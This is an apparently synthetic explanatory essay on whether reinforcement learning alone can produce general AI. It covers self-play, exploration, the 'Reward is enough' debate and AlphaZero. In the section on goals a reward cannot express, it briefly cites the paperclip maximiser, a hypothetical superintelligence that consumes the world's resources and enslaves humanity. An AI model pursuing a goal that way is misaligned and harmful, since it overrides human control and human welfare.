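# Reinforcement learning alone as a route to strategic and general AI: the evidence from war games and the debate

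## What reinforcement learning is, and what it would mean to use it alone

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. The program tries actions without being shown the correct one and receives rewards, sometimes much later. A learning rule then makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. Engineers use RL to control robots and tune language models, and researchers have long tested it on games because games have clear scores and can be restarted freely. Some researchers think that, in a rich enough world, reward is enough to produce general intelligence with little or no human data. As evidence, they point to agents that learned war games such as StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Stratego. How far those agents support this view depends on what went into building them besides the reward, and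 therefore on what it means to use RL "alone".

### Agents, rewards and returns

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and faces a new situation. In a StarCraft match, the observation is what the screen shows, an action is an order to a unit, and the reward might be 0 at every step until the end, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. A reward that comes only at the end is called a sparse reward. Designers who find it too sparse can use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for intermediate steps they think will help, such as destroying a tower.

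The agent's policy is the rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns an observation into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the total reward from step t onwards with later rewards discounted:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. A smaller γ gives delayed rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a win a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.00003 as much, and training would give the agent almost no push towards an attack that takes that long to succeed. In games with a definite end, designers can set γ to 1, and with a sparse reward the return is then the final result.

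A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a given situation if it follows its current policy. A chess player who glances at a board and thinks White is winning makes a similar estimate. If a win is worth +1, a loss −1, and draws never happen, a value of 0.6 means an 80 per cent chance of winning.

### Learning from a single win

The policy gradient is the family of learning rules behind most of the war-game agents, and a toy case with one decision shows how it works. An agent can attack or hold. Its policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and attacks with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At the start θ is 0, so p is 0.5. The agent attacks and wins, for a return of +1. The simplest rule of the family, REINFORCE, then makes this change:

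new θ = old θ + step size × return × (slope of ln p with respect to θ)

For an attack, the slope is 1 − p, here 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, θ rises by 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 to 0.2, and the probability of attacking rises to about 0.55. A second winning attack would raise the probability to about 0.59. If the first attack had lost, θ would have fallen to −0.2 and the probability to about 0.45. None of these updates requires anyone to know whether attacking is a good idea.

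Real policies have millions of parameters, but the arithmetic is the same. A match may contain thousands of actions but has only one result. After a win, the rule credits every action, including blunders, and only the average over a great many matches separates the good from the bad. Value functions help with this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, sets out the standard version, in which the rule multiplies by the return minus the estimated value. Suppose the toy agent's position already had an estimated value of 0.6. A win is then 0.4 better than expected and moves θ by 0.08, whereas a loss is 1.6 worse and moves it by −0.32. If attacking wins 80 per cent of the time, these changes cancel on average, as they should, because the average return from attacking equals the estimate.

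A further refinement, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits how far one round of learning can move the policy. As Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) explain in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, PPO divides each action's new probability by its old one and stops rewarding changes that push this ratio outside a set range. They used PPO to train their agent for Generals.io, an online war game played on a grid, and OpenAI used it for its Dota 2 agent.

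### Self-play, and why it can go round in circles

An agent learning a two-player game needs an opponent. In self-play, the opponent is the agent itself or an earlier copy of it. IBM researchers were already using this method in 1992 for their backgammon program TD-Gammon. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves at the same rate as the agent and requires only computing time.

Most of the theory concerns zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) measures a policy's exploitability, the average amount a worst-case opponent would win from it when the two alternate seats. At a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is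 zero, so no opponent can do better than tie in the long run. This guarantee doesn't ensure that the policy will take advantage of weak players, and it doesn't hold in games with more than two sides or partly shared interests.

Whether self-play reaches the equilibrium depends on the game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) separates transitive games, where a strategy that beats B also beats everything B beats, from non-transitive ones. In a transitive game, playing against the latest version of oneself works, because a new version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard non-transitive game, the only equilibrium is to play each move at random a third of the time. Suppose the agent currently plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. Against this policy, paper scores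 0.25 a game on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so learning shifts the agent towards paper. Once paper is too common, scissors does best, and after scissors, rock again. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's account of its StarCraft II agent, likens this to a creature chasing its tail, and points out that army units in StarCraft counter one another in much the same way.

Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, started REINFORCE exactly at the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium, where each move is played one-third of the time, and it drifted away in all ten random seeds. A large entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choices spread out, slowed the drift but did not stop it. At equilibrium every move earns zero on average, but each game still ends in +1, 0 or −1, and updating on these individual results moves the policy off the equilibrium. From there, further updates push it around the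 equilibrium rather than back towards it. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) plots the same behaviour as circles around the equilibrium.

Researchers have several ways to fix this. In fictitious self-play, the agent trains against a mixture of all its past versions, so it loses reward if it forgets how to beat rock. Experiments in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) suggest why this helps. As naive self-play cycled on a variant of rock-paper-scissors, it quickly found policies for all three moves, which are enough to build an equilibrium. Another fix is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a reference policy.

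Researchers disagree about how complex a solution the problem needs. Many had concluded that ordinary policy gradients were unsound for games with imperfect information, where players cannot see everything that matters. Rudolph and colleagues tested this with over 7,000 training runs on five such games, and the specialised game-theoretic methods failed to beat well-tuned generic ones, including PPO. This is consistent with the drift that Holeček and Lisý saw, because they ran bare REINFORCE, while the generic methods that did well also restrain the size of each update. Cycling looks like a defect of the naive method with fairly simple remedies. More importantly here, those remedies contain no knowledge of any particular game.

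### The exploration problem

Exploration is harder, because an agent has to come across some reward before it can learn from it. Suppose it has ten options at each of twenty steps and only one exact sequence earns anything. A policy that picks at random finds that sequence on average once in 10²⁰ tries. Straka and colleagues built a simulator that runs over 40 million turns of Generals.io a second on one graphics processor. At that speed, with twenty turns to a try, the first success would take about one and a half million years. Until then every return is zero, so every update under the REINFORCE rule is also zero and the agent learns nothing from its failures.

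Theorists have simplified the problem further. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a "combination lock", a chain of states in which the good action moves the agent one link along, the bad action ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the end. The probability that random choices succeed shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. The deep-sea example in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) has a chest that a random policy reaches with probability (1/2)^N, where N is the number of steps. An agent needs only about (N + 1)/2 attempts if it has some reason to keep heading for the chest and corrects one wrong turn at a time. For N = 50, that is roughly 25 attempts, compared with about a quadrillion for a random policy.

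Real games are usually easier to learn than a combination lock, since many different sequences win. Two random players who finish a game of Go still produce a winner, and learning can start from that result. Generals.io is harder. To win, a player must find and capture a base hidden in fog, and Straka and colleagues report that a random policy rarely finds it. They started training with the two bases a few cells apart and moved them further away as the agent improved. This kind of easy-to-hard schedule is called a curriculum. StarCraft is harder still. DeepMind counted up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, with thousands of actions before the result, and judged that without prior knowledge a system had "almost no chance" of finding good strategies. That judgment, which was about the methods of 2019, led the company to use human games.

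Human examples make success much more likely. In imitation learning, the system trains a policy to predict what people did in recorded examples. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes RL from imitation by the feedback each uses, which in RL is a reward for the agent's own behaviour and in imitation is the gap between that behaviour and an expert's. If a policy copied from people picks the right option 90 per cent of the time at each step of the twenty-step task, it completes the whole sequence about once in eight tries, which gives RL many successes to learn from. But imitation offers no direct incentive to do better than the people in the recordings, and a small mistake can lead the agent into situations that no recording covers.

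Pretraining applies a similar idea on a far larger scale. A language model learns to predict vast amounts of mostly human text before it receives any reward. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) argues that such a model has far more prior knowledge than the policies in older RL work, and that this may be the key to efficient exploration. It leaves open whether exploration can give a model new abilities or only sharpen those it gained in pretraining. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the chance of sampling a correct solution still decays exponentially with the length of the reasoning. At 200 steps, the same 90 per cent policy succeeds less than once in a billion tries.

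### Four meanings of "alone"

People who write that a system learned by RL alone may have any of the following in mind.

1. Only the rules and a win/loss reward. The agent starts from scratch, meaning from random parameters with no human examples of how to act, and the sole feedback is the result. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, is the best-known case.
2. No human examples, but a shaped reward or a designed curriculum. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent, learned without human demonstrations, on dense rewards that its designers wrote by hand.
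3. Human examples first, then RL. AlphaStar began by imitating human StarCraft players and improved from there.
4. RL on a pretrained language model. The reward may be as bare as a mark for a correct answer, but the policy that earns it has already absorbed a large share of what people have written.

The boundaries between these categories are not always sharp. Like AlphaZero, the Generals.io agent had a pure win/loss reward and no human games, but its training did not get going without a curriculum that moved the two bases closer together, so strictly it belongs with OpenAI Five. That curriculum conveys far less about how to play than a table of rewards for particular achievements does, so a fair comparison has to consider how much help the designers supplied as well as whether they supplied any.

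Under any of the four meanings, a system may also rely on a simulator and on built-in search. A simulator of a computer game can be exact. When Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games through theirs, every cell matched on every turn. Outside games, somebody has to build the model of the world, and it tends to be simplified. Holeček and Lisý report that emulators for cyber defence gain speed by simplifying the attacker, the defender or the network, and that one dogfight simulator gives each aircraft the complete picture instead of what its own sensors would show. An agent trained in such a simulator may learn the simplification. Built-in search, which AlphaZero uses, is a procedure written by people that tries out possible moves and replies before the agent chooses a move. When a system searches, some of its strength comes from the search and from having the rules, or a learned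 model of them, available during play.

The four meanings lead to different forecasts of AI progress because they imply different bottlenecks. If rules and results are enough for systems to learn in many domains, progress depends on computing power and good simulators, a shortage of human data matters much less, and systems may find strategies that no person has shown them or foreseen. If RL works mainly by building on human examples, progress depends on how much good human data exists and how far reward can improve a system beyond it. A forecaster who credits reward with what came from human replays will expect success in the next domain too early. People have already drawn opposite conclusions from AlphaStar. DeepMind presented it as strong evidence that general-purpose learning techniques can scale to complex settings with many actors. A forum essay of the time, *AlphaStar: Impressive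 for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, praised it for getting RL to work at all in so vast a space of situations, but denied that it brought artificial general intelligence (AGI) any closer.

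## The claim that reward is enough for intelligence

DeepMind's optimistic reading of AlphaStar fits a more general argument that four of its researchers, including Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, published two years later. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities associated with intelligence all serve to maximise reward. If this is right, AI researchers need a rich environment, a reward and an agent that is good enough at getting it, rather than a separate theory for each ability.

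### A hypothesis and a conjecture

Silver and colleagues make two claims, which need different evidence. One, their reward-is-enough hypothesis, is that some environments are so complicated that no agent could collect much reward in them without perceiving, remembering, planning and dealing with others. An agent that collects a lot of reward there must therefore have those abilities, whether it learned them, inherited them or got them from a programmer.

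They conjecture that a powerful RL agent, placed in such an environment, will in practice learn these abilities by trial and error, and that this could be a complete route to AGI. They offer no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need, and they acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning fails. The combination lock described earlier is close to such an environment. An agent that earns the lock's reward has learned every step, as the hypothesis implies, but an untrained agent may never reach the reward.

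Silver and colleagues expect the abilities to appear as by-products of a simple reward that has nothing to do with them. This is stronger than the observation that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by rewarding the agent whenever it names an object correctly.

"Reward is enough" allows for human help. The agent's environment may contain teachers, tools and libraries, and a person may supply the reward. An agent that learned partly from people is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence for the stricter view that RL can produce intelligence from scratch.

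### How one reward could demand many abilities

The paper's first example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To eat well, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle nuts of different shapes on branches that move in the wind, choose places to bury them, and remember those places months later. Other squirrels steal, so it also benefits from misleading them about where the nuts are. A squirrel that lacks one of these abilities goes hungrier than one that has it. This gives a reason why each ability exists, which a theory of memory or vision alone does not.

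The paper's closing discussion gives a stranger example, in which an agent receives a reward of +1 for every round pebble it collects. The agent could begin by learning to recognise pebbles and walk to beaches where they are common. To collect more, it would have to understand how tides move them, then use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry stone, and perhaps found a company. Silver and colleagues argue that the choice of reward may not matter much, because almost any goal becomes demanding when an agent pursues it far enough in a world like ours. That is plausible for an agent that really does maximise pebbles. But a learning agent might only pick up pebbles within reach, since its learning rule strengthens actions that have already brought reward and it may never discover quarrying.

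They derive individual abilities in the same way:

- **Perception.** Engineers usually train vision systems on labelled images and count the errors. Reward weighs errors by their consequences. Mistaking a crocodile for a log costs a swimmer more than a walker, and turning one's head to check costs time and energy, so an agent that maximises reward also has to decide when looking is worthwhile.
- **Language.** An agent that understands a shouted warning avoids harm, and one that can negotiate for food eats better. Silver and colleagues doubt that predicting text is sufficient, because speakers use language to change what others do, and because new situations call for things that nobody has yet written.
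- **Social skill.** Other agents are part of the environment. Anticipating them raises reward, and so does bluffing. An opponent who adapts may force the agent to randomise its choices. A reward-maximiser can also take advantage of weak opponents, which a Nash equilibrium strategy need not do.

The argument that reward leads to language depends heavily on the environment. A hungry agent in a town benefits from English because the townspeople already speak it. In a world without speakers, a group of agents would have to invent a language, and it might be far simpler than ours.

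A mathematical result supports part of this reasoning. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can carry out many different goals on request, each made up of several sub-goals in sequence. They proved that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can recover from it an approximate model of how the environment works. The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible sub-goals and notes which it pursues. A competent agent tends to choose the likelier one, so enough of these choices reveal the underlying probabilities. If p is the true probability that an action has a given result, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

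√[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For an even chance (p = 0.5) and a shortfall of 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51, and about 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any such model.

The original proof applies only to environments that the agent can see in full, which excludes most war games. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to hidden information and to less general agents. Both results are good evidence that an agent needs knowledge of the world to succeed broadly. But both assume an agent that already succeeds at many goals, so they don't settle the disputed question of whether a single reward, such as hunger, would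 produce one.

### The charge of circularity

Critics soon questioned whether the hypothesis was falsifiable. In *Building artificial intelligence*, an essay for TechTalks, the data scientist Herbert Roitblat reduced it to three steps: intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, achieving goals means maximising reward, and so maximising reward explains intelligence. In his view this explains nothing, just as the student in Molière's play explains nothing by saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

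Roitblat also compares the paper with the behaviourism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who tried to explain speech by past rewards. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that a person looking at a painting might say "Dutch", "crooked" or "let's get some lunch". Skinner could suppose a suitable past reward for each remark, so his theory predicted none of them. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) likewise links the hypothesis to behaviourism, and to the economists' picture of people as pure maximisers. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison and replied that an RL agent, unlike Skinner's subjects, can build and use an internal state, such as a memory or a model of its surroundings.

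The hypothesis is circular if "intelligence" simply means success at getting reward. This is less damaging to the claims about particular abilities, because an experimenter can test whether an animal recognises faces without mentioning reward. The claim "An agent trained only to avoid hunger in this environment will learn to recognise faces" could be wrong. But if it were, a defender could reply that the environment did not demand the ability, the algorithm was too weak, or training was too short. Silver and colleagues explicitly allow for algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. With all three excuses available, no experiment could refute the hypothesis, and Roitblat seems to be right about this.

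One way to defend the claim is to read it more modestly. A lecturer at McGill University presented the paper to students in 2025 as "a thought experiment" about whether the pursuit of reward could serve as one overarching problem for a fragmented field. On this reading, the paper proposes a research programme, and its value depends on what researchers build with it. The conjecture can be properly tested only if somebody specifies the environment, the algorithm and the budget in advance.

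A defender of the claim can also explain behaviour that earns no visible reward by supposing that the agent rewards itself internally, for example for reducing surprise. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that such rewards can explain observations afterwards but are hard to test. Silver and colleagues do not rely on this defence. They reject minimising surprise as a complete account of intelligence because it cannot direct an agent towards whatever goal its designers choose.

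Roitblat also objects that reward can only select among actions an agent can already take. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly like a bat, and AlphaZero's designers supplied the rules of the game, the list of possible moves and a method of searching through them. The objection holds for elementary actions but not for combinations of them. AlphaZero combined legal moves into new opening sequences that nobody had given it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, replied to Roitblat that neural networks have eventually managed the tasks that arguments like this one ruled out. That record is a reason for caution about declaring things impossible, but it does not show how an agent finds a rare and useful combination of actions, which is the exploration problem that Roitblat's objection in effect restates.

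### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection favours whatever reproduces, and after some four billion years it had produced human beings. In *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence*, also for TechTalks, Ben Dickson accepts this as evidence that the hypothesis is sound in principle, but he objects that the process would be hard to repeat. Simulating evolution from the beginning would require a model of the early Earth, whose exact state nobody knows, and enough computing power to run it for billions of simulated years. Starting eight million years ago would shorten the run, but the simulation would then need to include millions of species that had evolved together. Dickson thinks that anything coarser than a quantum-scale simulation would probably be inaccurate, though he does not estimate the computing power required.

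A quantum-scale simulation is surely more than the task requires because, as one of Dickson's readers pointed out, only the parts of the world that affect the agent matter. Silver and colleagues add that AI need not copy evolution's method, since an artificial agent can pursue a reward other than reproduction and learn by means other than mutation and crossover. Evolution was one slow procedure, and a better one might need far fewer resources, but we can't infer how many fewer from evolution.

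People and animals learn quickly within a lifetime, but they do not start from random parameters. Silver and colleagues themselves suggest that selection for fitness may explain the brain of a newborn, and that trial and error then helps turn it into the brain of an adult. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, and they concede that such knowledge cannot come from the animal's own experience. Dickson goes further and counts even a robot's ready-made limbs and cameras as prior knowledge, and so as "cheating on the reward-only approach". Biology thus offers examples of learning very slowly from almost nothing and of learning fast with a great deal of inherited knowledge, but no example of learning fast from scratch, which is what developers of RL agents would most like to have.

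Critics who argue from biology disagree about whether evolution maximises anything. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that it optimises reproductive fitness but deny that the animals it produces pursue any single goal. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that organisms need only be good enough to survive, and that much of evolution's innovation comes from organisms escaping competition by moving into new niches. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, and no common scale ranks one above the other. If this is correct, evolution is a precedent for an open-ended search for novelty at least as much as for reward maximisation. Silver and colleagues claim only that one can describe evolution as maximising fitness "at an abstract level". That claim is compatible with much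 of what Hamidi and Deacon say, but it makes evolution a weaker precedent for reward maximisation.

### Goals that a reward cannot express

Other objections concern the form of the reward, a single number at each step. They bear most directly on Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that we can express any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of such numbers. Reward-is-enough is a different claim, about the abilities an agent would need to pursue one particular reward. Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two hypotheses.

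Vamplew and colleagues object that most real tasks have several conflicting aims. Silver and colleagues had already argued that a single reward can combine the aims as a weighted sum, but a weighted sum cannot represent every compromise. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The fast one scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the safe one 0 and 10, and the balanced one 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced route always scores 4, while either the fast or the safe route scores at least 5. But an owner who cares most about the lower of the two scores would prefer the balanced route. The problem in this example comes from adding the scores, since a single reward equal to the lower score, given at the end of each trip, would make the balanced route the best choice.

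A single number cannot represent preferences in which any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed, if both vary continuously. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a simple condition under which preferences need a two-dimensional reward for this reason. If scores come in a limited number of steps, a single number with a large enough weight on safety gives the same ordering.

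Another limit is that a Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest situation and action, not on how it got there. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. Precup and Singh, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, also co-wrote this paper. In one of the paper's examples, with rooms and buttons added here for illustration, a robot passes through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and must press a different colour in each. Red then blue is acceptable, and so is blue then red, but pressing the same colour twice is not.

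Let the rewards in the first room be a for red and b for blue, and in the second room c for red and d for blue. The four policies then earn:

- red, blue: a + d
- blue, red: b + c
- red, red: a + c
- blue, blue: b + d

The total rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of the four numbers can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting does not help, because it shrinks c and d equally for every policy. A Markov reward fails here because the correct button in the second room depends on what happened in the first, but the reward for "room two, red" is the same whatever happened there.

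Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by picking sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

The problem is easy to fix in this case. If the robot's situation includes the colour it pressed last, a reward of 1 for changing colour expresses the task exactly. *Reward is enough* allows this, because it defines an environment so that what the agent receives, including the reward, can depend on the whole history of the interaction. However, a longer memory gives the agent many more situations to learn about.

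Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a set of preferences must be like for a Markov reward to represent it. They proved that a reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other.
2. Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
3. Independence: preferring A to B does not change when each is mixed, at the same odds, with some third outcome.
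4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step.

The two-room task violates the last axiom. The robot should prefer blue after red and red after blue, so the first step reverses its preference instead of scaling it.

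Limits on average risk can break independence. An animal might want as much food as possible while keeping its average safety margin at zero or above. If option A offers 5 units of food with a margin of 0, and option B offers 10 units with a margin of −1, the animal must choose A. But suppose a coin flip decides whether the animal gets its chosen option or spends the day in its burrow, with no food and a margin of +1. Choosing A now gives an average of 2.5 units of food and a margin of +0.5, while choosing B gives 5 units and a margin of 0. Both options meet the limit, so the animal should switch to B. Hamidi and Deacon argue that hunger, temperature and other bodily needs work as limits of this sort, so no single reward can represent an animal's goals.

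Bowling and colleagues leave open whether people's goals should satisfy the axioms. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, similarly treat reward as a language for expressing preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. One can ask which preferences any such language can express.

All this refutes the reward hypothesis in its unqualified form, but weakens reward-is-enough much less. An agent could become intelligent by pursuing one goal even if it could not be given every conceivable goal. Vamplew and colleagues come close to granting this. They agree that a single reward suffices for knowledge, learning and imitation, and that an agent might in principle develop several internal drives in the service of one external reward, as animals did under natural selection. They think building in the separate aims would be easier and safer. They liken the pebble collector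 to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that uses up the world's resources and enslaves humanity to make paperclips. This comparison gives a reason not to build such an agent, but it assumes that the method could work.

The goal of a war game is unusually easy to state exactly as a reward, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Even so, a reward may fail to single out one way of playing. Skalse and Abate show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy, because if the mixture is optimal, each of the three moves is optimal too. It takes an opponent who adapts to penalise a predictable player, so in such games the incentive to be unpredictable has to come from the environment.

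### The alternatives, and how much is enough

Silver and colleagues also consider alternatives to reward. They argue that prediction can help an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. Imitating people limits the agent largely to what people already do, and a fixed collection of data has the same weakness. In their example, an agent would be unlikely to learn how to build a mechanical nut harvester from recordings of squirrels gathering nuts, no matter how many it had. These are fair arguments against relying on prediction or imitation alone, but not against starting with human data and continuing with RL, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar.

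The opposite worry is that reward gives an agent too little to learn from. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a reply to Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay on learning from experience, gives the example of a programmer whose code fails a test. The failure shows that something is wrong, an error message may show where, and a colleague can explain why. A single number shows only that something is wrong. The 2021 paper already contains an answer, because its agent receives observations as well as rewards, and an error message or a colleague's advice is an observation. The agent can learn to predict what it will see, build a model of its surroundings and watch how others behave, all to earn more reward later.

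This is a good answer, but it changes what "enough" means. Reward is then enough to define the agent's goal, while most of what the agent learns comes from other sources. For example, an agent that reads a library because reading earns reward would satisfy the hypothesis, even though its developers would still have to provide the library.

The paper doesn't estimate how many steps of experience the agent needs, how long they take to collect or how much computing power they use. *What's Next if Reward is Enough?* (Rajagopal, 2023) lists other questions that remain even if the hypothesis is true: which algorithm the agent should use, what its reward should look like, and how it can adapt quickly to new tasks. Richens and colleagues provide a rough minimum for the training required, since training an agent to handle a wide range of long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model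 of its world. That requirement is modest for a board game whose rules fit on a page, but nobody knows how large it is for a kitchen with children in it.

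## Go and chess: AlphaZero learned from the rules and self-play

RL without human examples has had its clearest success in Go and chess, which have rules that fit on a page, a board that both players can see in full, and an undisputed result. Between 2015 and 2020, DeepMind built a series of programs for these games and removed human input one piece at a time, so the programs can be compared to estimate how much each piece contributed.

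### From human games to none

The first program, AlphaGo, began with imitation learning. DeepMind trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts and then improved it with a policy gradient. A second network learned to predict who would win when the policy network played itself. During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to search ahead. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1 in March 2016. According to Google DeepMind (2017), these early versions learned from thousands of games by amateurs and professionals.

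*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random parameters and learned only by playing itself. Its input was the black and white stones on the board, whereas AlphaGo had also received hand-designed features. Within months, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it did not use rotated and mirrored boards as extra training data, an aid that suits only Go.

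### How AlphaZero trains

AlphaZero has one network that, for any position, produces a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three candidate moves, A, B and C.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then tests this first guess by looking ahead. Each simulation starts from the current position and plays moves for both sides until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates the new position, and the search updates the average value of every move on the path that led there. At each branch, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

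score = Q + k × P × √(total tries of all moves here) / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and k is a constant. The second part favours moves that have a high probability or that the search has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 simulations the search has tried A 60 times with an average value of 0.1, B 30 times with 0.3, and C 10 times with −0.2. With k = 1 the scores are about 0.20, 0.40 and −0.11, so the next simulation tries B, although the network gave A a higher probability.

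In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. If 200 of them try move A, 560 try B and 40 try C, the search gives these moves probabilities π of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. AlphaZero picks its move at random with these probabilities, and plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z of +1, 0 or −1. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gave a low probability.

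Every position in the finished game now has two training targets, the search's recommendation π and the result z. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ + c‖θ‖²

- The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, it equals 0.64. After a defeat it would be 1.44.
- The second term, summed over all moves a, penalises the gap between the network's probabilities and the search's. In the example it is about 1.09, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network had matched the search exactly. Reducing it makes B more likely and A less likely.
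- The third term, with a small constant c, penalises large parameters. This discourages the network from memorising individual games.

The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero's search compares the alternatives in each position, so a 200-move game yields 200 examples of which move to prefer. This is a much richer signal than the single result that REINFORCE learns from. Strictly speaking, the policy learns by imitating the program's own search, and the reward affects it only through the value estimates and any simulations that reach the end of a game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games, adds that self-play puts these examples in a useful order, from easy to hard.

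### What the matches showed about human data

AlphaZero's training runs were short, and in each game it won its match against a leading program.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60–0–40 |

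In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program with extensive human chess knowledge built in, after four hours of training. That time is a little misleading because DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's AI chips. One chip would have needed about five years for the whole chess run. AlphaZero needed no human examples, but it did need far more practice than a person gets. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, and AlphaZero played roughly 240 times that many.

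AlphaGo Zero provides better evidence on what human data contributes. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. However, this compares self-play with imitation alone, whereas the original AlphaGo used imitation followed by RL.

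AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, is a fairer test of that combination. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. After 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. Master also had hand-designed input features and an older method of evaluating positions, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games or show that they were harmful. It does show that a program could become stronger without human games than any program that had used them.

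The more famous result, AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, is weaker evidence on this point because the newer program also had a better network. The AlphaGo Zero team measured the network's effect in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. With the training data held fixed, a more modern type of network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

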